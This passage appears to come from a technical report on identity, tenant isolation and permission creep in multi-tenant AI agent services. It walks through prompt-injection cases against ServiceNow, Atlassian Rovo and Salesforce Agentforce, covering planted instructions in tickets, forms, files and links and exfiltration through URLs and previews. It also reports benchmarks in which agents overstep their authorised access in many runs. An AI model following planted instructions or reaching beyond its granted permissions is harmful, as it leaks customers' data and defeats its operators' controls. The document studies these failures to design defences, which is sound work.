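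ServiceNow initially responded by replacing the secret and withdrawing the example agent. AppOmni calls these "point-in-time fixes", because a customer may have copied the same pattern into its own integrations or built an equally powerful agent. It recommends requiring a second login step when a provider links an account, reviewing every agent before it goes live, and removing unused agents. For the second login step to work, the script that links the account must carry out the check; changing the setting that names the linking method isn't enough. AppOmni sells a product for securing ServiceNow agents, but these measures don't require it.

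### Why a secret common to all customers is a tenancy failure

A credential in a multi-tenant service should settle which tenant its holder may reach. ServiceNow's secret settled only that the caller knew a string present in every customer's copy. In the notation that Baig and colleagues use for entitlements, with *s* standing for anyone who held the secret,

E(*s*) = every customer with the new providers active

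The caller selected one of those customers by choosing where to send the message. Each customer had a separate instance, but this didn't prevent the failure because the same key worked on all of them. Microsoft's identity service Entra had a related flaw in 2025, in which a token obtained in one customer's directory could work in another's.

A shared secret also leaks more easily than a separate one, since any holder can leak it. Suppose a service has 1,000 customers, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking its secret each year, independently of the others. With separate secrets, the operator should expect one exposed customer a year. With a shared secret, the chance that at least one customer leaks it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a single leak exposes all 1,000 customers, so the expected number exposed rises to about 632.

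Costello's demonstration took over one customer's instance and read nothing belonging to any other customer, so it was not itself cross-tenant access. But customers shared the same secret, which made BodySnatcher a flaw in the whole platform rather than in one company's settings. Costello told TechInformed that all customers were at risk because the powerful example agent came with the product.

Giving every customer its own secret would have tied each session to a customer, but not to a person. Someone who obtained Alder's secret could still have impersonated any Alder employee by typing that employee's email address. An operator has to check both the customer and the person behind each session.

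### How planted text changes a session that began correctly

Suppose Dana has logged in herself, and the service has correctly identified her and her working tenant. The shopper's complaint can still put "birch" into one tool call, and it can also change what the agent later treats as Dana's working tenant, role or standing instructions. Where the service stores that information determines how long the change lasts and whether any check catches it.

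| Where the service keeps it | What planted text might change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | A false statement that Dana has moved on to Birch's tickets | Until the conversation ends |
| Agent memory | A saved instruction to copy every refund summary to an outside address | Until someone deletes it |
| Writable session record | The working tenant, from Alder to Birch, or the role, from reader to administrator | Until the server resets the record |

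When the false statement is in the conversation history, the model may rely on it instead of Dana's own words each time it reads the context. The risk is greater in long conversations, because services often have the model summarise the earlier part to save space, and a careless summary can drop the fact that a statement came from a shopper's complaint. For example, "The complaint says that Dana has switched to Birch" can become "Dana has switched to Birch", and the model can then no longer tell where the claim came from.

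Agent memory, the notes that an agent saves for later conversations, can delay the effect of an attack. The agent may read a complaint on Monday, save a line from it as one of Dana's preferences, and act on that line on Thursday, after Alder has closed the ticket. If the service files memories under Dana's name alone, a line that someone planted in Alder's tickets can steer the agent while she works for Birch. One customer's data then influences work for another, even though no server has returned the wrong rows. Filing memories under both the user and the tenant prevents this, but the planted line can still do damage at Alder.

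A writable session record is the most dangerous of these places because server code may rely on it. History and memory affect the server only through the calls that the model makes, and the server can refuse a call. But if a tool lets the agent update the session record, and the server reads Dana's role from that record, planted text can lead the agent to change her role to administrator. The server would then allow her to delete tickets because it checks what administrators may do without verifying that she is one. The tenant and role therefore belong in a signed token or a record that only the server can write. The agent can keep its working notes elsewhere, as long as no permission check reads them.

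### Tickets, web forms, files and links

In four public demonstrations between June 2025 and September 2026, researchers used planted instructions to change what correctly authenticated sessions did in Atlassian's and Salesforce's products. The researchers did not rewrite a stored tenant or role in any of them, so there is less evidence for that kind of tampering in these products than for planted instructions.

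Atlassian makes Jira, which tracks tasks and support tickets, and Confluence, which holds a company's internal pages. In May 2025 it released an MCP server that gives outside AI applications access to both. A month later, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) showed how a stranger could use that server without connecting to it. The stranger filed a support ticket that contained instructions. When a support engineer had an AI assistant process the ticket, the assistant followed the instructions with the engineer's permissions, gathered internal data and wrote it into the ticket, where the stranger could read it.

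The attack therefore needed no outside website to receive the data, because support tickets already carry replies to customers. The data came from the tenant the engineer was connected to, so the demonstration did not cross from one customer to another. Waizel and colleagues also describe, but did not demonstrate, a possible attack through a business partner's stolen email account. They work for Cato Networks, which sells tools for controlling such calls.

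Willison (2025) calls the ticket attack an example of the lethal trifecta, his term for a combination of three conditions: an agent can read private data, takes in content from strangers, and can send information out. When he wrote, he did not know whether Atlassian had fixed the problem, and he doubted how much it could fix, since its server combined all three by design. He advised requiring a person's approval before the agent posts any reply that an attacker might see. Atlassian says in an undated note to customers that using MCP applications with its products is the customer's own choice. It lists prompt injection among the risks and recommends minimal permissions, human approval for changes, vetted tools and logging, but announces no specific fix for the ticket attack.

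A similar weakness appeared in Salesforce's customer database in 2026, with a web form in place of the ticket. A Salesforce feature called Web-to-Lead turns each submission to a company's online "contact us" form into a sales record. Researchers at Zenity Labs put instructions into such a form. The instructions had no effect until an employee's work led an agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform to process the record (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). The agent then looked up other customers of the same company and sent out names and deal sizes. SalesBleed, as Zenity called it, also stayed inside one tenant, because those customers were entries in that tenant's sales records, not other tenants of Salesforce.

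Salesforce's Trusted URLs control removes links to unapproved sites from an agent's output, but Zenity found a way around it. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, describes how the data could then leave without a click when the agent's answer displayed an image or when Slack prepared a link preview. PromptArmor, which assesses AI products for risk, notes in *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* that removing links covers only one channel and that an agent's tool calls need other defences.

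SalesBleed also involved impersonation in the everyday sense, because it let an outsider use the agent's identity as well as its access. Through Agentforce's connection to Slack, planted text could make the agent post phishing messages in a company's internal channels. Colleagues saw a message from an approved workplace assistant, with no sign of whose session had produced it, and the agent could take some posting actions without asking that person first.

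The two findings about Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, became public within days of each other in August 2026. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo collected tickets and Confluence pages, attached their contents to a web address the attacker controlled, and opened it, which let the attacker read the contents in the website's log. The user got normal suggestions and, on returning to the chat later, saw no trace of the theft.

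PromptArmor reports that this worked even after an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. The setting removed the search function but left the tool that opens web addresses. The Hacker News notes that only PromptArmor has reported this bypass, and objects to the label "zero-click" because the victim still has to give Rovo the document and ask for something. The narrower claim that Rovo sent the data without asking for approval is better supported.

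Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes an attack that begins when a signed-in user clicks a link. Rovo accepted a ready-made question as part of its web address and ran it as though the user had typed it, with no warning and no mark to show that it came from outside. The proof of concept took a private access key from a Confluence page. The technique also reached Jira and connected services such as SharePoint and Outlook, according to loacker's record of the flaw on the bug-reporting site Bugcrowd, *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*.

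RovoBlast is a hard case for models trained to rank instructions by source. The service had wrongly attributed the attacker's words to the user, so they arrived in the user's turn rather than as tool output, and the model had no basis for ranking them lower.

Varonis reports that Rovo's web address includes an organisation ID, and that if the ID was empty, Atlassian sent the user to their default organisation. Users could still reach only organisations they already had access to, but the same link worked at any company, and Atlassian was guessing the tenant when the link didn't specify one. If a helpdesk did this and Dana's default were Birch, a link she opened while doing Alder's work would start a session for Birch. Ra'fat's rule, that a step without a tenant fails with an error, would prevent this.

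| Demonstration | What it could reach | Did it cross between customers? | Fix status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian MCP server, June 2025 | Data open to the support engineer | No | No specific fix announced |
| Rovo, uploaded file, August 2026 | Data open to the victim, including connected services | No | Unfixed on 5 August 2026; no later fix confirmed |
| RovoBlast, August 2026 | Data open to the victim, including connected services | No | Atlassian fixed it on 8 July 2026 |
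| SalesBleed, September 2026 | Sales records open to the agent | No | Salesforce completed its fixes by 21 September 2026 |

Atlassian received a report of RovoBlast on 4 November 2025 and fixed it eight months later, in July 2026, by changing its servers so that links no longer ran instructions automatically. It paid a $6,000 reward, and loacker confirmed that the fix worked. PromptArmor reported the file attack on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later, but heard nothing more despite sending two reminders. The Hacker News could not establish whether the July change also affected the file attack.

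Zenity reported SalesBleed on 1 June. Poireault says Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August, and treats the matter as closed. 三村 gives a longer timeline, in which Zenity confirmed that fix on 19 August, then on 20 August a label showing who was behind a Slack post, and on 21 September a requirement to ask the user before posting. Neither the two Rovo disclosures nor the public material on SalesBleed reports an attack on a real organisation.

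According to The Hacker News, both Rovo findings put at risk the data that the signed-in victim can reach, but do not bypass permissions across the tenant. An attack on a clerk with access to one project could therefore expose only that project, while an attack on a consultant could expose letters from several clients if the consultant's connected mailbox contains them. In SalesBleed, the limit was the agent's own permissions, which in Zenity's test covered company accounts as well as the sales leads that the form created.

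Customers can limit what Rovo reaches, but the controls have gaps. Varonis recommends disconnecting unneeded services and keeping legal, personnel and financial material out of Rovo's reach, and it warns that customers can't fully uninstall the assistant. The Hacker News reports that administrators can block Rovo for particular applications. But on a site with several Jira applications, Rovo's chat and search remain available as long as any of those applications still has Rovo switched on.

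### Tying a session to one person and one customer

Ra'fat recommends a fixed record of user, tenant and role, but this would prevent a repeat of BodySnatcher only if the service verified the person and the customer before filling it in. For the helpdesk, that means a login through Alder's identity provider and a separate credential for each of Alder's integrations. An email address may help the service find an account, but it can't prove that the sender owns the account.

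The server also has to recognise the session when the next request arrives. When MCP still had its own sessions, a server could issue a session ID to recognise a returning client. MCP's security guidance warns against also treating that ID as proof of identity, because anyone who obtained Dana's session ID could then make calls as Dana.

The guidance describes a second danger for operators who run several servers with a shared message queue. An attacker who knows Dana's session ID can leave a message in the queue under that ID without logging in as her. Dana's client later collects the message and treats it as a genuine reply from her server.

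Under MCP's guidance, servers must not use sessions for authentication, and those that implement authorization must verify every incoming request. Session IDs must be hard to guess. The guidance also recommends that the server store each session ID with a user ID from a verified token, so that a stolen session ID doesn't work with a different user's token.

For Dana, this leaves a gap. A record stored under her user ID and a session ID would serve her work for Alder and her work for Birch equally well. A multi-tenant operator needs a longer key:

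`user ID : tenant : session ID`

The same key works for the handles that replaced protocol sessions in July 2026. It matters more there because an attacker can plant text instructing the model to pass a different handle. The server should compare the user and tenant stored with the handle against those in the current token and refuse the call if either differs.

Binding of this kind would have stopped BodySnatcher at its second step. It would not have stopped any of the four demonstrations against Atlassian and Salesforce, because each used a correctly identified session and data from the session's own customer. Binding can confine the damage from planted text to one customer, which protects Birch when someone attacks Alder but does not help Alder.

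### Impersonation and delegation in a token

An agent's request often passes through several services, and each has to identify the user behind it. The simplest method is to forward the token that the user's application sent. MCP's guidance forbids a form of this called token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token that was not issued for it and forwards it to another service. The receiving service can't distinguish the user's application from the MCP server, so its logs record the wrong source and any limits it sets for particular clients stop working. Someone who steals a token from one service can also use the MCP server to get into another.

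The usual alternative is to exchange the token for a new one. RFC 8693, published in 2020, defines this exchange for OAuth, the family of standards most online services use to issue access tokens. The helpdesk's agent service sends Dana's token (the subject token) to the issuer and can add a token of its own (the actor token). If the issuer allows the exchange, it returns a token meant for the next service.

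RFC 8693 permits both arrangements that *Identity Management for Agentic AI* contrasts, impersonation and delegation. An impersonation token gives the agent Dana's rights within a defined area and names only her, while a delegation token also names the agent. Impersonation in this sense is not necessarily an attack, since the issuer may have approved it, but the ticket server still can't tell whether Dana or the agent is acting.

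A delegation token for Dana's morning at Alder could contain the following.

```json
{
  "iss": "helpdesk-login",
  "aud": "ticket-server",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "helpdesk-agent" },
  "tenant": "alder",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796461800
}
```

The first two lines identify the token's issuer and the service that may accept the token. `sub` is the user, and `act`, short for actor, is the agent. `tenant` is the working tenant, and `scope` limits the agent to reading tickets. The last two values are times in seconds, and the token is valid for the ten minutes between them. An impersonation token could be identical but without the `act` line.

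With this token, the ticket server can let Dana delete tickets but refuse the same request from her agent. If the server takes the tenant from the token, the shopper's line about Birch fails, even though Dana has an account there. RFC 8693 also defines a `may_act` field, which identifies the party allowed to act for Dana. If her original token includes this field, the issuer can refuse an agent that she never approved.

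RFC 8693 defines `act` but leaves the tenant field to the operator, so two companies' systems may name that field differently or omit it. When one agent hands work to another, the token can record the earlier actors in nested `act` fields, but under the standard the receiving service must base its access decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor. The earlier names help an investigator reconstruct the chain of handovers, but they don't limit what the last agent may do.

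A signature protects a token from later changes but can't correct a mistake the issuer made when creating it. If ServiceNow's email rule had fed into a token exchange, the issuer would have produced a valid delegation token that listed the administrator as the user. The logs would have improved by recording that an agent acted, but they would still have listed the wrong person as the user.

The token also doesn't record who wrote the instruction. If the shopper's complaint makes the agent copy Alder's refund records into a reply, the request still comes from the right agent, for the right user and tenant, within the permitted ten minutes. The sample token would block the reply because it allows only reading. But a support agent that answers tickets needs permission to write, and that permission would let the leak through.

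### Asking the user before the agent acts

For leaks of that kind, the remaining safeguard in most of these products is to ask a person to confirm the action. In August 2025, a year before SalesBleed became public, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that it was changing the confirmation setting on agent actions such as commenting on a case or cancelling an order, because of prompt injection. The Slack actions in SalesBleed show why it is difficult to protect one action at a time. Developers have to decide whether each new tool needs confirmation, and an attacker needs to find only one that they missed.

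Asking the user to confirm an action protects better against planted text than against a false login. When Dana's agent has read a hostile complaint, Dana sees the question and may notice that she never asked for a reply full of refund records. In BodySnatcher, the question went to a conversation that the impostor controlled. Because an approval is only as reliable as the identity check before it, a service can send the question for important changes elsewhere, such as to the phone registered to the account.

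Developers also have to recognise which actions send information out. Posting a comment does, and so can opening a web address, because the address itself can contain data. In PromptArmor's test, Rovo treated opening an address as reading, and the address carried the tickets to the attacker. Asking Dana to approve every page that her agent opens would catch this, but she would soon approve them without looking. It is more practical to have the tool open only addresses that the user supplied or an administrator approved, and refuse any that the agent assembled itself.

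## Permission creep: authority that builds up over many steps

Permission creep occurs when an agent gains permissions over the steps of a long task and the service takes none back. The agent can end up able to do far more than the user asked, even if the service identified the user correctly, tied the session to the right customer, and decided every permission check correctly. This matters because an attacker who plants an instruction can use any permissions the agent holds when the model reads it.

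### Four ways authority accumulates

Authority builds up most simply when a standing grant outlives its task. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and credentials between tasks, describes tokens that outlast the consent behind them and permissions granted for one operation that an agent reuses for another. It found almost no research on retiring tokens that are no longer needed. Such grants were common before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1% of their permissions, and a count of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, of which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed.

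Permissions can also combine. An agent that may read payment records and send email can email payment records, even if nobody meant to allow that. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this semantic privilege escalation. Every call in the sequence is authorised, but their joint effect exceeds the scope the operator intended. The agent exploits no software flaw, and a system that checks calls one at a time allows them all.

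An agent can also extend its reach by delegating work. If it lacks a tool, it may pass the task to another agent that has it. If that agent has broader permissions or more tools, the first agent's limits no longer constrain the task.

The last mechanism is retained context. Whatever the agent has read stays in the model's context after the permission to read it ends. If the service withdraws access to Alder's payment records at noon, the agent can still use those it read at eleven, and the service doesn't check whether that use is allowed.

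### Five steps from Alder to Birch

Suppose Dana gives her agent one instruction that covers both clients: write up this week's refund complaints for Alder's support manager, then answer the oldest refund complaint at Birch. The service grants each permission when a step first needs it and keeps it valid until the conversation ends.

| Step | Permission the step needs | Permissions the session holds | Can Alder's data leave through Birch? |
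|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read Alder's refund tickets | `alder:tickets:read` | `alder:tickets:read` | No |
| 2. Look up the refunds in Alder's payment records | `alder:payments:read` | Both of the above | No |
| 3. Save the write-up as an internal note at Alder | `alder:notes:write` | All three of the above | No |
| 4. Read Birch's oldest refund complaint | `birch:tickets:read` | All four of the above | No, because the agent can't yet write to Birch |
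| 5. Reply to that complaint | `birch:replies:send` | All five | **Yes** |

Alder's data can leak at step 5, in the reply to Birch's shopper. The ticket server checks that Dana may reply to tickets at Birch, which she may, but it doesn't check where the content of the reply came from. The complaint might contain a planted request for details of similar refunds. Or the complaint might be honest, and the model might mention an Alder shopper's refund because it seems a useful precedent.

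Changing when permissions start and end changes the danger but doesn't remove it. If the service had granted all five permissions at the start, the agent could have leaked Alder's tickets as early as step 2, as soon as it had read them. If each permission expired after its step, a planted line at step 5 could no longer make the agent fetch more of Alder's payment records, but the agent could still copy the records from step 2 into the reply because they would still be in its context. Withholding `birch:replies:send` from Dana's agent would not help either if that agent could hand the reply to another agent that writes to every customer's tickets.

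Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, offer a way to count this excess. At each step they take the permissions within the agent's reach, remove those that the step needs, and count the rest. The sum over all steps is the capability-step exposure:

CSE = Σ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|, summed over every step *t*

Aₜ is the set of permissions available at step *t*, and Pₜ is the set that the step needs. The exposure for Dana's task is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. If the service granted all the permissions at the start, each of the five steps would have four spare permissions, for a total exposure of 20. If permissions expired after each step, the exposure would be zero.

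Yu and colleagues also measure creep directly, by separately counting the permissions that a task has already used and will not need again. In Dana's task, this count is 10 whether the service grants permissions at the start or one by one. The service can reduce the early excess by granting permissions later, but it can reduce creep only by revoking them.

The same pattern appears in the 12 scripted workflows that Yu and colleagues replayed. Mean exposure was 26 when everything was granted at the start and 13 when each permission was granted on demand. An agent with access to everything in its area had an exposure of about 117. The stale part was 13 in all three cases. These figures follow from how Yu and colleagues built the workflows and which permissions they made available, so they test the measure, not the behaviour of agents.

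In a separate trial, a small open model, Qwen2 7B, had to read, draft, send and archive a message. After it had sent the approved message, a planted delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second one to an outside address. The model tried to send it in all 12 attacked runs. It succeeded in all nine runs where the permission to send had persisted and in none of the three where the permission had expired. It completed the legitimate task every time. A test of one model on one workflow can't establish how often expiry would help. The expiring permissions also came from a script that already specified what each step needed, which a real service would have to work out.

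### Agents overreach without an attacker

Dana's agent may also collect more than its task requires without outside prompting. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to draft a follow-up email. It already has the contact record it needs, but it also reads private sales history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

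Each of the 648 tasks has a permitted route that is sufficient but takes some effort, and a forbidden shortcut that looks useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its runs but overstepped its authority in 57%, and only 40% of its runs both succeeded and stayed within bounds. Of the 13 models, those that completed at least 90% of their runs overstepped in 43% to 61%. Models that overstepped less often mostly completed fewer runs. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, overstepped in 3% of runs but completed only 27%.

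These tasks are designed to tempt the agent to overreach, so the rates don't estimate how often it does so in ordinary use. Most of the overreach was avoidable, since 86% of the analysed tasks had at least one run that succeeded without it. But when human reviewers checked 20 tasks, they found a workable permitted route in only 70%. The most common fault was collecting too much data early. In a service like the helpdesk, that would leave more data in the context for a later step to leak.

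Tool failures make permission creep worse. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models that could choose between a sufficient tool and a more powerful one. Most sometimes chose the more powerful tool when they didn't need it, and did so considerably more often after a tool had failed.

Attackers can exploit an agent's readiness to use whatever is available to it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attacks against each of four models in each of two agent designs. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded when the agent decided each step as it went, and 79.05% when it made a plan first. The attacks were carefully crafted and the models included DeepSeek-V3, which dates from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest models. In this test, too, the more capable models tended to do worse.

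Training reduces agents' tendency to use more authority than a task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) compared a trained and an untrained model, both given the same rules about using as little authority as possible. The trained model's rate of safe task completion was 34 percentage points higher. It still needed explicit instructions on unfamiliar interfaces, and the paper acknowledges that training can't provide the same guarantee as a permission gate.

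### Four cases from 2025 and 2026

Three of the following cases are demonstrations by security researchers. Salesloft Drift was a real theft and the only case here that crossed between customers.

| Case | Made public | What the attacker starts with | What comes within reach | Crossed between customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | March 2026 | An agent running in a customer's project | All of that project's storage, and some of Google's private software | No |
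| Google Dialogflow CX | July 2026 | The right to edit one chatbot | Every chatbot with custom code in the same project | No |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | November 2025 | The right to file a ticket | Records open to the administrator who runs the agent | No |
| Salesloft Drift | August 2025 | Tokens stolen from the vendor | Data at many of the vendor's customers | **Yes** |

**Vertex AI** is a Google platform that companies use to build and run agents inside a project, the unit in which Google Cloud groups a customer's resources. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes how each deployed agent ran with a Google-managed account, called a service agent, that had broad rights by default. The researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, deployed an agent with a tool that revealed the account's credentials. With these they could read every storage bucket in the customer's project, whatever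 the agent's job was, and download private software images from Google's own repositories. The Hacker News covered the finding on 31 March in *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts* (2026).

In this case the excess authority existed from deployment. The same credentials also carried Gmail, Calendar and Drive scopes that customers could not edit. These scopes had no effect alone, because opening a mailbox also required a permission that Google did not grant by default. But an administrator who later granted that permission for an unrelated reason would have made the scopes usable, perhaps without knowing they were there.

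Google revised its documentation and changed the deployment process. It recommends that customers replace the default account with one of their own that has only the rights the agent needs. Unit 42 also asked whether the credentials could alter the software images that Google uses for all customers, which would have given an attacker a way to reach other customers. Google confirmed that its controls prevent this.

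Dialogflow CX, Google's chatbot service, lets developers add their own Python code to a conversation. According to Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), all the chatbots in a project that used this feature ran their code in one shared environment, and that code could overwrite the program that ran it. Someone with permission to edit only one of these chatbots could therefore take over all of them, read their conversations, and make them ask users for passwords. Google's logs did not record the change, and an attacker could restore the original settings afterwards.

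The attacker would have to be a malicious insider or someone who had compromised a developer's account (The Hacker News, 2026). Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google finished fixing it in June 2026. Neither company knows of any real attack. The damage would have been limited to one project, which usually belongs to one Google customer. But if an agency had run chatbots for several clients in one project, all of those clients would have been exposed.

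Dialogflow CX had an earlier flaw of the same kind. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail*, developers with permission to edit a chatbot's connections to outside services could use the service agent's token, which extended their rights from one chatbot to the whole project.

Costello showed how one ServiceNow agent could recruit another (The Hacker News, November 2025). By default, agents that a company published to the same chat channel joined one team and could find each other. If an agent couldn't finish a task, a background component looked for another agent on the team that could.

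Costello created a ServiceNow user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. The user filed a ticket with instructions in its description. When an administrator asked a harmless agent to categorise the ticket, that agent recruited a second one that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello's instructions led agents to give a user administrator rights or to email data out of the company.

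AppOmni explains that the agents ran with the rights of whoever started the conversation, so both acted as the administrator. The recruited agent had more tools than the one that recruited it but the same user rights, so a check that compared those rights would have found no increase. Everything happened inside one customer's instance. ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation.

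Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Salesloft stored a token for each customer to connect Drift to that customer's Salesforce records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that a thief used these tokens from 8 to 18 August 2025 to export large volumes of data from many companies. The thief then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that might open further systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

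Salesloft's *Trust Center* traces the theft to the company's GitHub account, which the intruder had entered between March and June. From there the intruder reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google first described the problem as limited to Salesforce, but on 28 August it advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. The intruder had also used some of the tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

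The damage in this case came from standing grants that one vendor held for all its customers. No agent misbehaved, and nobody needed to plant any text. Larsen and colleagues add that Salesforce's core platform had no flaw. In terms of the union formula, the vendor's entitlement covered every customer that had connected Drift, and the thief gained all of it. A company could have limited its own agents carefully and still lost data through Drift.

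The thief also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens without a person's approval. Short-lived access tokens give little protection when refresh tokens are stolen too. A chat agent has to work while the customer's staff are asleep, so it probably needs some standing authority, but the receiving service can still limit which network addresses can use that authority. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses. Accepting only those addresses would have blocked the thief's connections through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

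### Credentials that expire and can only shrink

If Dana's agent had a credential that expired when the task ended, it would lose that access afterward, but the credential would still last through all five steps. During the task, the agent would keep permissions it no longer needed, just as it would if the credential never expired. To reduce that exposure, the service has to issue authority separately for each step.

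Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that does this for every tool call.

1. The model proposes a call and states its purpose, chosen from a fixed list.
2. A policy engine outside the model checks the request against rules that the developer wrote in advance.
3. If the request passes, the engine signs a token for one kind of action on one resource. In a sample banking policy, a token for a payment lasts 30 seconds and works once.
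4. A gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool.

The policy engine applies seven conditions. The agent must not be in quarantine, the tool must be in the catalogue, and the policy must allow the stated purpose. Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, must come from a trusted source and not only from text the agent retrieved. The agent needs a high enough trust score, which falls each time the engine refuses a request, and must already hold any permission the policy requires first, such as reading a balance before paying. Finally, the new permission must not complete a combination that the policy forbids.

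An agent can pass authority to another agent only in a form that is no wider. If the original token allows action *a* on resource *r*, with *b* uses left, expiry time *e* and *d* further handovers, the new token must satisfy:

*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*

Under the last condition, every chain of handovers must end. The gateway checks the whole chain, back to the token that the policy engine issued. In controlled tests, AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

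If the first agent in Costello's demonstration had held a token to read one ticket, it could have passed on only the right to read that ticket. That limit would be enough protection if the recruited agent had no other source of authority. But if the policy engine would give the recruited agent its own token to change records, the first agent could ask it to change them. The engine then has to decide whether the recruited agent should have that token for this request. AppOmni therefore recommends separate teams, each with only the agents that one task requires, so that a harmless agent can't contact a powerful one.

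Forbidden combinations address tools that are dangerous together. For the helpdesk, a rule could bar any session from holding both `alder:payments:read` and `birch:replies:send`. However, if the system counts only valid tokens, the permission to read Alder's payments will have expired by step 5, and the rule will allow the reply even though the records are still in the context. The rule therefore has to cover what the session has already read as well as what it may still read.

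Checking the source of arguments has a similar limit. The check can ensure that the reply goes to the right shopper at Birch, but the contents may still be unsafe. Checking the body the same way would block most useful replies, because an agent normally writes them from retrieved tickets.

Information-flow control labels each item of data by its source, keeps the label attached as the agent uses the item, and refuses calls that would move it to the wrong place. If the labels identified customers, the system would label the payment records "Alder" and keep anything derived from them out of messages at Birch. Using a separate conversation for each customer is still simpler.

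### What privilege control costs in lost usefulness

Two benchmarks supply most of the evidence. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 949 versions of those tasks with planted instructions. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks that aim to cause direct harm or steal data. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran both benchmarks with and without AgentCap. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that plans its tool calls first, with and without information-flow control that keeps untrusted data out of sensitive calls.

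| System | Benchmark | Attack success without the control | Attack success with it | Ordinary tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |
| Flow control in *SPA* | AgentDojo | 0.4% | 0% | 24.0 points |

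AgentCap prevented most of the attacks that succeeded without it. During attacks, it reduced the share of user tasks that agents completed by at most 4.2 percentage points, and GPT-4o on AgentDojo completed slightly more tasks with it. Issuing each token took less than a tenth of a millisecond, a negligible delay.

The attacks that still worked against GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some aimed only to change what the agent wrote to its user, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Some used arguments the policy did not protect, and others arrived through a field nobody had labelled as untrusted. The last two groups exploited errors in the policy, which a developer would have to find. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once and left testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work, so zero successes on these benchmarks doesn't mean AgentCap is unbreakable.

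The result for flow control looks much worse, but most of the protection in that experiment came from other sources. Without flow control, only four of the 949 attacks succeeded. Adding it stopped those four but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%. In about half of the runs, the system stopped the agent before it acted, typically because the plan used one tool's output as an argument for a more sensitive tool. Many ordinary tasks work this way, such as looking up an invoice and then paying it.

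Neither benchmark has several customers in one system, so neither measures the effect of labeling data by customer. Labeling data only "Alder" or "Birch" might interfere less with legitimate work than labeling it "untrusted", because most work for Alder uses only Alder's data.

### When narrow grants get in the way

Many engineers doubt that anyone can list the permissions for an open-ended task in advance. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* observes that an agent discovers new subgoals as it works, so the authority it needs changes, and an estimate made at the start can be too narrow or too broad. If Dana asks her agent to find out why refunds have risen, it may need delivery records she didn't expect it to need.

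AgentCap's modest losses are only partial evidence on this question, because its developers wrote each policy after reading the benchmark's task descriptions. Progent, an earlier system they ran for comparison, is closer to open-ended use because the model writes a policy for each task as it arrives. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78% for AgentCap and 81% with no control. The generated policies often blocked legitimate calls because the calls used values the model had not anticipated.

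Rules can also conflict. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao analysed their own customer-service policy, they found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another excluded. Their software detects such conflicts before deployment.

False alarms may have lasting effects as well. AgentCap's trust score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value at each refusal, so one refusal lowers it to 0.56. The sample banking policy requires 0.8 for a payment. Each normal call closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so after one mistaken refusal the agent would need 79 normal calls before it could pay a bill again. The developers tried 23 settings and none blocked a legitimate request, but each trial included only one legitimate request.

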